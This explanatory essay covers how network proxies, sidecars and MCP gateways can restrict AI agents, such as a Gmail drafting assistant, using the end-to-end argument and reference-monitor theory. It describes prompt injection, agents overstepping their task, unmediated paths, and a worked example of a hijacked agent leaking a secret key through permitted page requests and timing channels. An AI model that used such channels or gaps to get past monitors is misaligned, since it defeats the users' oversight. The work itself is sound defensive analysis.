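# Controlling AI agents from the network path when the services they call cannot be changed

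## Limiting an AI agent without changing the services it calls

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a named function that takes arguments, such as one that searches a mailbox or sends a message, and a tool call is one request by the agent to run a tool. Many tools act on an outside service, such as a mail provider, a code host or a payment system. To use the service, the agent needs a key, which often permits far more than the user wants the agent to do. Only the service's operator can offer a narrower key. If the operator doesn't, a device on the network between the agent and the service might restrict the agent instead, by reading each request and refusing those the user has not allowed. Companies have long used firewalls and proxies in this way to restrict people and ordinary programs.

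### Why the key is too broad

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop that starts with an event, such as a message from the user. The runtime, which is the ordinary software around the model, combines that message with the chat history, stored memories and descriptions of the available tools, and sends it all to the model. The model returns structured text. If the text contains a tool call, the runtime runs the tool, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches a limit on the number of steps.

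Tool results and the user's instructions thus end up in one list, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model may follow them as if the user had given them. Prompt injection is a large part of why a sentence such as "never send mail" in the agent's own instructions is a weak control. Pirch and colleagues treat such sentences as suggestions that later text can override. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* that an agent cannot reliably enforce limits on itself, because the program doing the enforcing is the one that needs restraining. They add that agents also overstep when no attacker is involved, by doing more than the user asked.

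A check outside the agent does not depend on how the model behaves, and the credential is the natural place to look for one. The simplest credential is an API key, a long secret string that gives whoever presents it the permissions attached to it. Many services instead use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without the password. The program requests one or more scopes, the user approves them on a consent screen, and the service issues a token limited to those scopes. Google defines a Gmail scope by the kind of data and the level of access. The user can accept or decline a scope but cannot write a new one.

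Scopes cover kinds of operation, while a task concerns particular messages and people. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, trace how a restriction gets lost between the two. Suppose a user wants the agent to send one summary to Alice. The resulting credential allows the agent to send mail, and the service checks that the token is valid, but nobody confirms that the mail is the summary or that the recipient is Alice. The user also grants the scopes before the agent has made a plan, when nobody knows which permissions the task will need, and a developer who wants a working agent has an incentive to request many.

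### The mail assistant

For example, a user wants a mail assistant to search and read the mailbox and prepare new drafts. The assistant must never send or delete anything, and moving a message to the Trash counts as deleting it. The user reads each draft and presses the send button.

Google's setup guide for connecting an agent to Gmail lists two scopes for the user to add. The first, gmail.readonly, covers reading, and the second, gmail.compose, is officially described as "Manage drafts and send emails". In the April 2026 revision of Google's published description of the Gmail API, the methods for creating, replacing, sending and permanently deleting a draft all accept the same four scopes. A token that lets the agent draft an email therefore also lets it send that email and overwrite or permanently delete drafts the user wrote.

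Microsoft divides mail permissions differently. Its *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared* permission allows creating, reading, updating and deleting mail, but not sending it. With that permission alone, the same assistant could delete any message it can access.

Operators revise their permissions, but on their own schedule. In a Microsoft forum post, *Mail.Write permission granularity*, poiuytrez (2021) asked for a way to create messages without the combined right to read and write the mailbox, and received no comments. Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026) announces a different refinement, under which a program will need a separate, higher permission from 31 December 2026 to alter the subject, body or recipients of mail that has already arrived. Google may soon close the mail assistant's gap itself. According to its *MCP Tools Reference*,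 the scopes gmail.drafts and gmail.drafts.create now suffice for making a draft through Google's own tool server for agents, although the setup guide still has users request gmail.compose. But a user who wants a further restriction, such as "drafts to colleagues only", would again have no scope for it. Below, the assistant holds the two scopes from the guide, and Gmail stands for any service that its operator will not change.

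### What a request reveals on its way

When the assistant creates a draft, its software sends an HTTPS request, which is a web request inside an encrypted connection. Each of four steps exposes different information to a device on the network path.

1. Name lookup. The agent's machine asks a name server for the numeric address that belongs to the host name gmail.googleapis.com. This question has traditionally travelled unencrypted, so any device on the path can read the host name. If the machine encrypts its lookups, only the name server can.
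2. Connection. The machine opens a connection to the numeric address. Every device on the path sees both addresses and the port number, which indicates the type of traffic. The address is a poor guide to the service, because large operators run many services from the same addresses.
3. TLS handshake. TLS is the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic and proves the server's identity. In its first message the agent's machine normally gives the server name in readable form, so that a server with several sites can present the right certificate. A newer extension, Encrypted Client Hello, hides this name too.
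4. The request itself. From here on TLS encrypts everything. The request has a method (POST), a path (ending in "drafts"), headers, which include the token, and a body with the recipients and text of the draft. A device without the encryption keys sees only how much data flows, and when.

To send that draft, the assistant would make a second request with the same host name, method and token, but with a different body and a path ending in "drafts/send". A device that reads only the handshake can detect only that the assistant contacted Gmail twice, so it has no sound basis for allowing one request and refusing the other. To read the path, the device must either decrypt the traffic in transit, which is called TLS interception, or receive the request in readable form because the agent connects to the device openly.

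When an agent uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents find and call tools, a proxy cannot tell from the URL path which tool the agent is calling. An MCP server offers a list of named tools and, according to Google's *MCP Reference*, translates between the AI application and an external service. Google's *Gmail API release notes* announced a developer preview of Gmail's MCP server on 22 April 2026. Calls to its tools all go to one address with one method, and the tool's name appears only in the body. According to *Envoy* (Avlasov and Hughberg, 2026), conventional proxies pass bodies along as streams of bytes without interpreting them, which is fast and uses little memory, but a proxy that applies rules about tools may have to hold the entire message until it finds the tool's name, which can be at the very end. The proxy then needs a limit on message size so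 that a hostile sender cannot exhaust its memory.

An MCP server that lacks a tool for an action may not prevent an agent from taking that action. Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server*, an early setup guide, lists nine tools, none of which sends or deletes mail. But the accompanying token includes the gmail.compose scope, so an agent that holds the token and can reach Gmail's ordinary interface can send mail without using the MCP server. The server's operator can also change the list of tools. A later edition of Google's *MCP Tools Reference* mentions a tool for moving messages to the Trash.

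### Where the device can stand

A middlebox is a device or program that sits between the two endpoints of a connection and does more than forward traffic. A middlebox that restricts an agent can sit on the agent's side, in front of the service, or at its own address between the two.

On the agent's side, the usual control is an egress proxy, which all outgoing requests are supposed to pass through. A sidecar is a small proxy that serves a single agent or program. Tran and colleagues propose giving every agent a sidecar that can allow a request, remove sensitive parts from it, refuse it or ask the user. The sidecar takes its rules from a separate control system that the agent cannot reach. They present this as a reference design to guide research rather than a finished product.

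A gateway is a middlebox that the agent addresses openly and that forwards permitted tool calls to the service. Avlasov and Hughberg give the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on the code host GitHub. GitHub's MCP server may offer dozens of tools, of which this agent needs perhaps three, all read-only. The gateway verifies the agent's certificate, extracts the tool's name from the message, and refuses the call unless the tool is on that agent's allowlist. Avlasov works at Google and Hughberg at Tetrate, which sells products based on Envoy, the open-source proxy used in their example. Their post is good evidence of what the software can do, but it contains no measurements of how well the restriction holds up. A gateway doesn't need to intercept traffic, and it can keep the service's key so that the agent never has it. On its own, however, it governs only the calls the agent chooses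 to send through it.

The third position is directly in front of the service, where a reverse proxy receives every request for that service, wherever the request started. The same rules therefore apply to an agent on an employee's home computer and one in the office. Only someone with control over the service's network can install a reverse proxy. A company can put one in front of an old internal database whose software it cannot alter, but not in front of Gmail, because Google controls that network.

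For the mail assistant, the main kinds of control compare as follows.

| Control | What it can read | What it could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Numeric addresses and ports | Whether the assistant may connect to Google's addresses at all |
| Server-name filter | The host name, unless the agent's machine encrypts it | Whether the assistant may reach Gmail; drafting and sending look alike |
| Intercepting proxy | Method, path, headers and body | Allow requests that read mail or create a draft; refuse those that send or delete |
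| MCP gateway | Tool names and arguments in the calls it receives | Allow the tools for searching, reading and drafting; refuse all others |
| Mail service | The request, the token and the mailbox itself | Refuse sending and deleting by every route, if the operator offered such a rule |

The mail service has information that no middlebox has. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, Gmail's MCP server can omit items from its answer because a detector suspects prompt injection in them or an administrator's data policy forbids their release. The end-to-end argument, a classic principle of network design about which functions belong at the endpoints, starts from such advantages. But these advantages do not help a user who needs a rule the service does not offer, and the value of a middlebox to that user depends on three questions.

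The device can limit only the traffic that passes through it. According to Google's *Restricted Scopes*, the broadest Gmail scope also covers IMAP, SMTP and POP3, older mail protocols that do not use web requests. An agent with a token for that scope could send mail over SMTP, which a web proxy does not read, unless a firewall blocks it. When a user connects Gmail to Claude.ai, Anthropic's hosted AI assistant, the calls to Gmail start from Anthropic's servers and do not pass through a proxy on the user's own network.

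The device can't always tell what a request will do from the name of the operation. Suppose the user also lets the assistant sort mail with labels, under a broader scope. In Gmail, Trash is a label, and Google lists it among those a program may apply. A rule that allows labelling based only on the operation's name would therefore also let the assistant discard mail. To prevent this, the device has to read which label the request contains, and the rule's author has to know that applying the Trash label discards the message.

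The user also has to trust the device itself. An intercepting proxy reads private mail, a gateway may hold the keys to many accounts, and both run software that has its own faults. If the device shares a machine with the agent, the agent may also be able to change the device's rules. Pirch and colleagues found a related weakness in all four agents they examined: the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text.

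## The end-to-end argument and where a permission check belongs

A rule such as "never send or delete mail" could be enforced in the agent's own software, in a proxy or in Gmail. Network engineers have argued since the early 1980s about the more general question of whether a function should be part of the network or part of the programs that communicate over it. The debate starts from *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* by Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), whose main example is copying a file.

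### Careful file transfer

A program has to copy a file from computer A to computer B without damaging it. One part of the program reads the file from A's disk and passes it to the network, which carries it to B in packets. Another part writes it to B's disk. Saltzer and colleagues list five threats: A's disk may return wrong data, the software at either end may copy the data incorrectly, a processor or memory chip may briefly fail, the network may lose, change or repeat a packet, and either computer may crash partway through.

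Even if the network's designers make it almost perfectly reliable, they have dealt with only one of the five threats, and the program still has to guard against the rest. It can use a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents. After writing the copy, the program reads it back from B's disk, recomputes the checksum and starts over if it differs from the original's. This check also catches any damage from the network, so the network's reliability affects how often the program must retry but not whether the final copy is correct.

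In general, a network cannot completely provide a function that needs the "knowledge and help of the application standing at the end points". Saltzer and colleagues add that an incomplete version in the network may still improve performance. For instance, if a network drops one packet in a hundred, the chance that a file of n packets arrives whole on the first attempt is 0.99ⁿ, or about 37% for 100 packets and 0.7% for 500. Repairing some losses along the way is then well worth doing, but the program still needs its final check.

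An incomplete version can also mislead people. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gateways joined several local networks. A checksum protected each packet between gateways, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. Programmers assumed that the checksum made transfers reliable. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, which corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

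Two shorter examples in the same paper are closer to permissions. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet, notified the sender whenever it delivered a message. This notice was of little use to applications, which needed to know whether the receiving computer had acted on the message, and only the receiving application could confirm that. Similarly, a network can discard duplicate packets that it created itself, but if an application repeats a request because no answer came, the repeat looks like a new message. In both cases the network lacks information about what the receiving program did, and a rule against deleting mail depends on the same kind of information.

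### What the argument does not rule out

Saltzer and colleagues called the end-to-end argument a guideline rather than an absolute rule, and thought it too simplistic to give the lower levels of a system no part in reliability. The argument is often summarised as "keep the network dumb", which goes further than they did. Slides from the network equipment maker Cisco (2001) separate two ideas that are both called the end-to-end argument. One is the technical claim that the edge must do whatever the middle cannot do well, and the other is a "moral" version, "Network bad. Endpoints good", which is a design preference.

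The technical version of the argument can't be applied until someone has decided what the ends are. In a live telephone call over a packet network, playing slightly damaged sound is better than waiting for the network to resend it, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. Someone listening to a recorded message can't ask, so accuracy matters more than delay. The network and the speech may be identical in both cases, but when the message is recorded, the receiving end is a storage system instead of the listener.

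The file-transfer example also assumes that both ends want the transfer to succeed. In *Rethinking the Design of the Internet*, Blumenthal and Clark (2001) ask what happens when they don't. Besides spam and attacks by strangers, they describe a growing perception that consumers' own software acts as a "double agent", passing on information about them to other parties. They also note that earlier proposals for adding functions to the network were meant to help an application work, while newer ones, such as firewalls, are often meant to stop something from happening. They write that an end-to-end argument was never appropriate for a requirement that can only be met inside the network.

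Blumenthal and Clark set two conditions for any such control. The traffic must pass through it, and it must be able to read enough of the content to decide. Both conditions also apply to a proxy for agents. They are less strict about whether the control must catch every case. Their example is a web browser that records taxable purchases. Some people would switch to a modified browser, so the authorities would have to estimate how many and judge whether the loss is acceptable.

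They also distinguish devices "in" the network, whose failure can affect everybody, from devices attached to it to serve one application. A sidecar or gateway for agents is an attached device, so the traditional worry about complexity in the core of the Internet hardly applies to it.

### From location to trust

*Middleboxes No Longer Considered Harmful* (Walfish, Stribling and colleagues, 2004) accepts that middleboxes will remain in use but objects to how they operate. A firewall normally has to sit on the physical path and read packets addressed to other machines. In the paper's proposed Delegation-Oriented Architecture, every computer has a permanent identifier, which its user or administrator can point to a middlebox of their choice. Senders then address their packets openly to that middlebox, and the user can switch to another one later. Walfish and colleagues hold that this upholds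 the end-to-end argument because the ends decide which functions to hand over.

An MCP gateway resembles this design because the agent addresses it explicitly. But whoever can choose a middlebox can also stop using it, so the user or administrator must make that choice for an agent, and the agent's own software must be unable to change it. Walfish and colleagues also keep some middleboxes on the physical path to protect against attacks that flood a network with traffic.

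In *The Rise of the Middle and the Future of End-to-End*, an Internet Architecture Board document, Kempf and Austein (2004) regard the loss of trust between users as the most important change in the Internet over the preceding 15 years. They want designers to define which elements of a protocol trust each other and to draw boundaries accordingly. They write that intermediaries can protect users but can also insert their own policies, such as censorship.

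Ten years after their 2001 paper, Clark and Blumenthal revised the principle itself in *The End-to-End Argument and Application Design* (2011). They argue that a function belongs at a point where the application's users can trust it to do its job, and they call this "trust-to-trust". In their example, a woman in St. Louis has a file copied from a computer in San Francisco to one in Boston. The two computers are the ends of the transfer, but they act on her behalf, and she has to decide how far to trust each of them. If she hands part of the work to a server she has chosen, that server counts as part of her end.

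On this view, a proxy that the mail assistant's user has chosen is on the user's side, wherever it runs. The agent's software may not be, even if it runs on the user's laptop. Clark and Blumenthal consider users' inability to trust their own computers far more corrosive to the end-to-end argument than servers in the middle. They also observe that one party's end may be another party's middle, as with the user's proxy, which is a third party in the connection from Google's position.

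They treat trust as limited to a role. A user may trust a router to forward packets but not to keep them secret, so a protocol should show each intermediary only what it needs. A proxy that checks drafts needs to see a good deal, because it has to read the requests that create them.

An alternative to putting the check somewhere else is to make the endpoint trustworthy. *An End to the Middle* (2009) proposes replacing middleboxes with trusted computing, in which inexpensive hardware confirms that a device is running a particular piece of software. This would solve only part of the problem for an AI agent. The hardware could confirm which runtime is in use, and perhaps which model, but the same model may behave differently after it has read an attacker's email.

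### The case for treating the agent as the endpoint

In a position paper of August 2026 that reports no experiment, Tran and colleagues apply the end-to-end argument directly to agents. They take the argument's test to be whether the endpoint can do the job completely. Here the job is egress control, meaning control over what leaves the agent, and they treat the agent as the endpoint. The agent fails the test because it cannot reliably restrain itself. A control outside the agent observes every outgoing flow and, they say, does the whole job. They conclude that network enforcement follows the end-to-end argument.

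They offer precedents from networking instead of measurements. SANE (2006) and Ethane (2007) were designs for company networks. In SANE, as Tran and colleagues describe it, a central server decides which computers may reach which services, and the network's switches only enforce its decisions. Ethane extended this approach and laid the foundation for software-defined networking. Ethane's central argument was that a network policy works only if all traffic passes through the point where it is enforced.

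A second group of precedents uses capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that permit a specific action. SIFF (2004), TVA (2005) and Off by Default (2005) were meant to keep unwanted traffic from reaching its targets. SIFF gives a sender's packets privileged treatment only after an exchange of capabilities. TVA requires a sender to get the receiver's permission first, and devices along the path discard traffic that lacks it. Off by Default blocks all communication unless a policy explicitly allows it. Tran and colleagues would likewise give an agent a few revocable capabilities for each task, each specifying a destination, a type of data and a purpose.

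SANE is a precedent for limiting which destinations an agent can reach, but not what it does there, because SANE's rules covered who may connect to whom. In SIFF and TVA, the receiver helps decide which traffic it accepts, whereas in the design for agents, a policy authority on the agent's side issues the capabilities and the service takes no part. The design therefore works with a service nobody can change, but it excludes the party with the most information about the request from the decision.

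Tran and colleagues acknowledge that controlling connections can keep an agent away from an unapproved service but can't stop it from telling an approved service too much. They therefore want to combine fixed rules with checks that take account of context. These checks would draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the roles of sender and recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is passed on. For example, an agent might appropriately share medical details with a health application but not with a restaurant-booking service. Tran and colleagues want to turn such norms into a function that runs on every message and takes the sender, the recipient, the task and labels on the data as inputs. The network would then serve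 as a reference monitor, a checker that no action can avoid.

In the proposed architecture, each agent's sidecar intercepts tool calls, file access, memory operations and messages to other agents, as well as ordinary network requests. It handles each action in three steps.

1. A classifier looks at the type of action, the sensitivity of the resource and the level of risk, and decides which kind of check the action needs.
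2. Clear-cut cases go to a rule engine, which applies access lists, tool permissions and rate limits. Other cases go to a semantic engine, which first collects the user's intent, the current task, the agent's role and its recent actions.
3. The sidecar carries out the decision and records it for later audits.

The separate system that supplies the rules, called the control plane, takes no part in individual decisions.

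The weak point is the semantic engine. Tran and colleagues criticise earlier defences for leaving a language model, whose answers are only probabilistic, to judge context. Yet their control plane also sends out a list of "approved models for semantic evaluation", so a model would apparently make some of the judgements here too, though it would at least be outside the agent. The labels are also a difficulty, because someone has to attach them correctly. Blumenthal and Clark wrote in 2001 that labels spare a device in the middle from having to work out what a message means, but put the burden on whoever produces the content.

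Tran and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their design. An attacker may manipulate the context the agent supplies so that the semantic engine approves an action it should refuse. The design covers only what an agent sends. Filtering what it receives would be much harder, because a malicious sender can avoid any channel the sidecar can inspect. Rules written in advance are poorly suited to agents that start sub-agents or pick up new tools while running. The sidecar also cannot monitor what an external service does with the data it receives.

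### The service is an endpoint too

This last limit is hard to reconcile with the claim that network control leaves nothing to complete elsewhere. The claim is plausible for leaks but much less so for a rule against deletion, which protects the mailbox. Gmail stores the messages and carries out the request, and only Gmail can tell what changed. If the function in question is protecting the mailbox, then under the end-to-end argument the check belongs at the service, and a proxy can provide only an incomplete version of that protection.

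The 1984 paper gives some support to each side. Saltzer and colleagues accept that a network can reasonably encrypt all traffic automatically, so that "a misbehaving user or application program" cannot expose information. But they add that checking a user's right of access to specific parts of the data is a different requirement, and that neither mechanism can fully satisfy both. Preventing an agent from leaking data falls under the first requirement, while preventing it from deleting the wrong message falls under the second.

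The end-to-end argument is advice for a designer who is free to place a function at either end. A Gmail user doesn't have that freedom and can't use the argument to make Google build the check. If Google doesn't offer the rule, the user can have either an incomplete check on the network path or no check.

The usual defence of an incomplete version, however, does not apply to the mail assistant's proxy, because there is no further check behind it. In the file transfer, the final checksum catches whatever the network misses, and the file is sent again. If the proxy lets a permanent deletion through, Gmail carries it out and the message is gone. The proxy is therefore justified only if it prevents enough harm and the remaining loss is tolerable, which is how Blumenthal and Clark judged the tax-recording browser. A user may also repeat the MIT programmers' mistake by believing that the proxy's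 protection is complete, and so give the assistant a more powerful token than before.

Drafting is the exception because the user reads every draft before sending it. As in the telephone call, a person at the end can catch and correct an error.

### Four kinds of permission

The two readings give different answers depending on what the user wants to restrict.

Restricting which services an agent can contact is the clearest case for control on the agent's side. Suppose the assistant may contact only Gmail and the company that runs its language model. A proxy can enforce this by checking host names, provided all the assistant's traffic passes through it. Gmail can't, because the assistant's connections to other services don't pass through Gmail. But every Gmail account is behind the same host name, so to confine the assistant to the user's own mailbox, the proxy also has to check which account's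 token a request carries, or add the token itself.

A proxy can enforce only some limits on volume. It can count requests and bytes, and refuse the hundredth draft in an hour. But the user may care about the number of changes in the mailbox, which can differ from the number of requests. If the assistant creates a draft, loses the reply and tries again, the proxy counts two requests, but the mailbox may hold one new draft or two, depending on whether Gmail processed the first request before the connection failed. "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" described this problem of duplicates in 1984. Only the service can resolve it, and only the service can see the total if the user runs a second agent through another route.

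Data leaving the mailbox has to be controlled mostly on the agent's side. Gmail can refuse to release a message, but it can't track the text after releasing it. The proxy can see where the assistant sends things next. It can't forbid every transfer, because an assistant with a hosted model has to send the mail it reads to the model's provider to work. For any other permitted destination, the proxy has to recognise mailbox content in an outgoing request, even if the model has summarised or translated it. Fixed rules will miss some of this content, and the semantic engine that Tran and colleagues propose would have to judge whether a request contains it.

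The service has the strongest claim to the permission check when a rule concerns the effect on stored mail. A proxy that can read the requests can refuse those for sending and deleting, because Google publishes a distinct operation for each. Its decisions are only as good as the rule author's knowledge of Google's interface, and if Google changes what a permitted operation does, the proxy will still permit it. For some rules, knowledge of the interface is not enough. For example, the assistant may prepare new drafts, and the user would presumably like it to correct them too, but it must not overwrite drafts that the user wrote. Correcting its own draft and overwriting the user's draft use the same operation, with a different draft number.

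A proxy could remember the numbers of the drafts that the assistant created, and allow replacements only for those. But suppose the user rewrites one of them on Gmail's website. That edit does not pass through the proxy, which still lists the draft as the assistant's and would let the assistant replace the user's text. The proxy could avoid this by refusing all replacements. The assistant would then have to create a new draft for every correction and, since it may not delete anything, leave the old ones for the user to delete.

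## What a monitor on the network path can enforce in principle

A proxy that refuses every replacement of a draft enforces a stricter rule than its user wanted. Computer security research since the 1970s helps explain when a monitor can enforce exactly the intended rule and when it can only enforce a stricter one.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out a US Air Force advisory panel's proposal for computers shared by people with different security clearances, any of whom might write a hostile program. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. He showed that a commercial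 system of the time did not meet these conditions. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory but suspended the check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse and test completely.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same conditions to AI agents and finds that rules written in an agent's prompt meet none of them. A middlebox can do better, but it can meet some of the three conditions more fully than others.

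A monitor can resist tampering if it runs on a separate machine, under an account the agent cannot use. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes an MCP proxy that runs in a separate process from the language model, so that the agent cannot modify the proxy's rules. A separate process gives little protection if the same user runs both the agent and the monitor, because coding agents have that user's full authority by default, as Li and colleagues point out.

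Size is harder to judge. The code that compares a tool's name with an allowlist can be short, and the proxy in *Causality Laundering* has four layers of fixed rules that people can test separately. But a proxy also contains code for encryption and for interpreting web requests, and a fault there can let a forbidden request through. A language model that judges requests can't meet the condition, because nobody can test it completely. Some written rules can't be fully analyzed either. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that, for a rule language with two counters that can go up and down, no program can decide for every set of rules whether that set ever forbids anything. A program can decide this for a narrower language whose counters only go up, which still covers spending caps and rules such as "send nothing after the user revokes access".

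The requirement to check every access has been called complete mediation since 1975. It also applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance, so a proxy that lets traffic through while it restarts does not meet it. No middlebox can achieve complete mediation alone, and *Causality Laundering* assumes that the agent has no other path to its tools. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes how an operator can ensure this by restricting outgoing traffic so that tool programs can reach only the machine that does the checking. Complete mediation then holds for the channels that the restriction covers.

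Unchecked paths are easy to overlook. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a checker inside an operating system's kernel, withdraws an earlier claim of "123 paths, 100% mediated" and discloses six paths without a check.

A monitor that covers all of an agent's traffic can still miss some of what happens to a mailbox. Wei and Xiong prove that an agent's effects stay within what the user granted if every effect passes a checkpoint and somebody has listed all the effects each call can have. They concede that for a service whose workings are hidden, this list is an estimate based on documentation, observed behaviour and changes between versions. If the list omits an effect, the guarantee fails without warning.

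Anderson saw little chance of securing a system by retrofit, and a proxy in front of an unchangeable service is a retrofit. But he allowed that an existing computer could host a secure query system if its builders were trustworthy and its users had only the query functions and could not write their own programs. The mail assistant comes close to this case because it has only three tools, whereas a coding agent with a command line can write and run programs.

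### Rules that a monitor can enforce by refusing

Even a monitor that meets all of Anderson's conditions can't enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied mechanisms that monitor a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break a rule. He counted firewalls among them. Such a mechanism can base its decision on what the program has done so far, but not on what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

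Schneider represents an execution as a sequence of steps, σ. For a proxy, each step is a request. Let Γ be the set of executions that a rule permits. The rule is a safety property if it satisfies the following condition:

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is an i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ for every τ

Here σ[..i] is the first i steps and τ is any continuation. A safety property requires that nothing bad has happened so far. Every violation happens at a definite step, and nothing the program does afterwards can correct it.

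Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. The argument has three parts:

1. The monitor observes a single execution, so the rule must be one that each execution satisfies or breaks by itself.
2. The program might stop at any moment. The monitor therefore cannot let a forbidden beginning pass in the hope that later steps will make up for it.
3. The monitor has to reject a bad execution after finitely many steps, so the violation must show by then.

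A rule that meets all three requirements is a safety property, but there are safety properties that no such monitor can enforce. For example, "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for a resource" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing.

Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. A similar monitor for the mail assistant would start in the state "no mail read". A request that reads mail would move it to the state "mail read", in which it would block all requests to services other than Gmail. The monitor needs only one bit of memory to record its state. Defining "read" and "send" is difficult because the rule's author must identify every way of doing either. Schneider warned that some ways of sending may be obvious and others buried deep in the system.

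### Changing and delaying requests

A proxy usually refuses a single request, returns an error and lets the agent carry on. According to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a gate of this kind can prevent wrong actions but cannot make the agent take the right one, so the remaining failures are omissions.

Edit automata formally model more powerful monitors, which can insert steps as well as suppress them. They can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Ray gives the example of a payment assistant that must eventually follow each payment with a confirmation. If a monitor has to decide immediately and allows the payment, the money is gone even if the confirmation never comes. If it refuses, it may block an assistant that was about to confirm. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives and then release both.

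A proxy that redacts requests, for example by removing a phone number from a draft and forwarding the rest, also changes what the agent does. Redaction can be less disruptive than refusal, but Ray proves that being able to replace one request with another does not let a monitor enforce more rules; the additional power comes from holding requests back.

*Kairos* (2026) bases its design on holding. A monitor on the agent's own machine keeps the agent's effects in a staging area until it has checked them. The argument for holding is that legitimacy often depends on the user's intent, which nobody can fully specify in advance, so a monitor that can only allow or block must either refuse legitimate work or let attacks through. Holding is harder on the network path because the agent often needs the service's reply before it can continue. The mail assistant can't revise a draft until Gmail has returned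 the draft's number. A proxy could send a made-up provisional reply, but it would have to tell the agent if the action was later refused, as *Kairos* requires of its own monitor. Otherwise the agent would carry on as if the draft existed.

The following table classifies four possible rules for the mail assistant. The rule about labels assumes that the user also lets it label messages.

| Rule | Monitor that can only refuse | Monitor that can also hold or alter requests |
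|---|---|---|
| Never send or delete mail | Can enforce it by judging each request on its own | Gains nothing |
| Create at most ten drafts a day | Can enforce it with a counter and a reliable clock | Could keep the eleventh draft until the next day |
| Label a message "answered" only if a draft reply comes before or after | Cannot enforce it exactly | Can hold the label until the draft arrives |
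| Let no outsider learn anything about the mailbox from the assistant's requests | Can enforce only a stricter rule | Can remove known items, but not every trace of the contents |

The rule's author can often write the rule so that the monitor doesn't need to hold anything. If the assistant must create the draft before it applies the label, the rule becomes a safety property, and the only additional behavior it forbids is the harmless one of applying the label first. Schneider's theorem permits such substitutions in general, because a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original one. In the extreme case, the stricter rule forbids everything. Rules are also easy to combine, since two monitors in series enforce both of their rules.

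### How much a permitted request can reveal

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how someone could run a borrowed program on private data without letting it pass the data to the program's owner. He distinguished three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places, such as files, where the program writes something that another program reads later. Legitimate channels, such as the bill for using the program, exist for another purpose. Covert channels, such as the program's effect on the computer's speed, were never meant to carry information. A program that calls no other program cannot leak, but Lampson considered total isolation impractical, and it is impossible for an agent whose job is to use outside services.

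Suppose an agent has read a 256-bit secret key, and its proxy lets it read any of 1,024 pages on one site. An attacker controls the agent through prompt injection and can see the site's request log. Each request can carry log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits through the choice of page, so the agent can send the attacker the whole key in 26 requests (256 / 10 = 25.6, rounded up), all of which the proxy allows.

The rule about outsiders is not a safety property, because whether information flows depends on a comparison between executions, and the monitor observes only one. For example, opening page 417 reveals something about the key only if a different key would have led the agent to a different page.

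A limit on the rate of requests delays the leak. At one request a minute the key takes 26 minutes, and at ten a day the last request goes out on the third day. A limit on the total number of requests is more effective. Five requests carry at most 50 bits through the choice of pages, and an attacker cannot feasibly guess the remaining 206 if the key is random. But two requests are enough to leak a four-digit PIN, which has about 13.3 bits, and one is enough for the answer to a yes-or-no question. The same limit would also stop a legitimate research task that needs thirty pages. If the agent keeps its memory between tasks, it can continue the leak in the next one, so the limit must apply across tasks. Lampson made the absence of memory a precondition for confinement.

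Fixed request forms reduce what each request can carry. If the agent can choose among 16 permitted pages, each choice carries 4 bits, so sending the key takes 64 requests. If only one page is permitted, the choice carries nothing. A search box that accepts 100 letters or spaces can carry about 475 bits, enough for the whole key in one request. Lampson estimated that a restricted form for bills would cut the leak to between a few bits and tens of bits. To remove the leak entirely, the caller has to determine everything the program puts into the channel. For an agent, the user could pick the pages before the agent reads the key. The requests then cannot depend on the key, but the agent cannot follow up on anything it discovers.

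The timing of requests can also carry information. Lampson suggested slowing a program down or generating spurious activity to hide its pattern, but acknowledged that this might be very inefficient. He suggested limiting the capacity of the covert channels as a more efficient alternative. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seems to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

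Information-flow labels let a monitor take into account what the agent has already read. As Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) explain in *FLOWSH*, each piece of data has a label that records who may read it, or whether its source is trustworthy. Anything derived from several pieces inherits the restrictions of all of them. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Before a request leaves, the monitor checks its recipient against the label of the agent's data.

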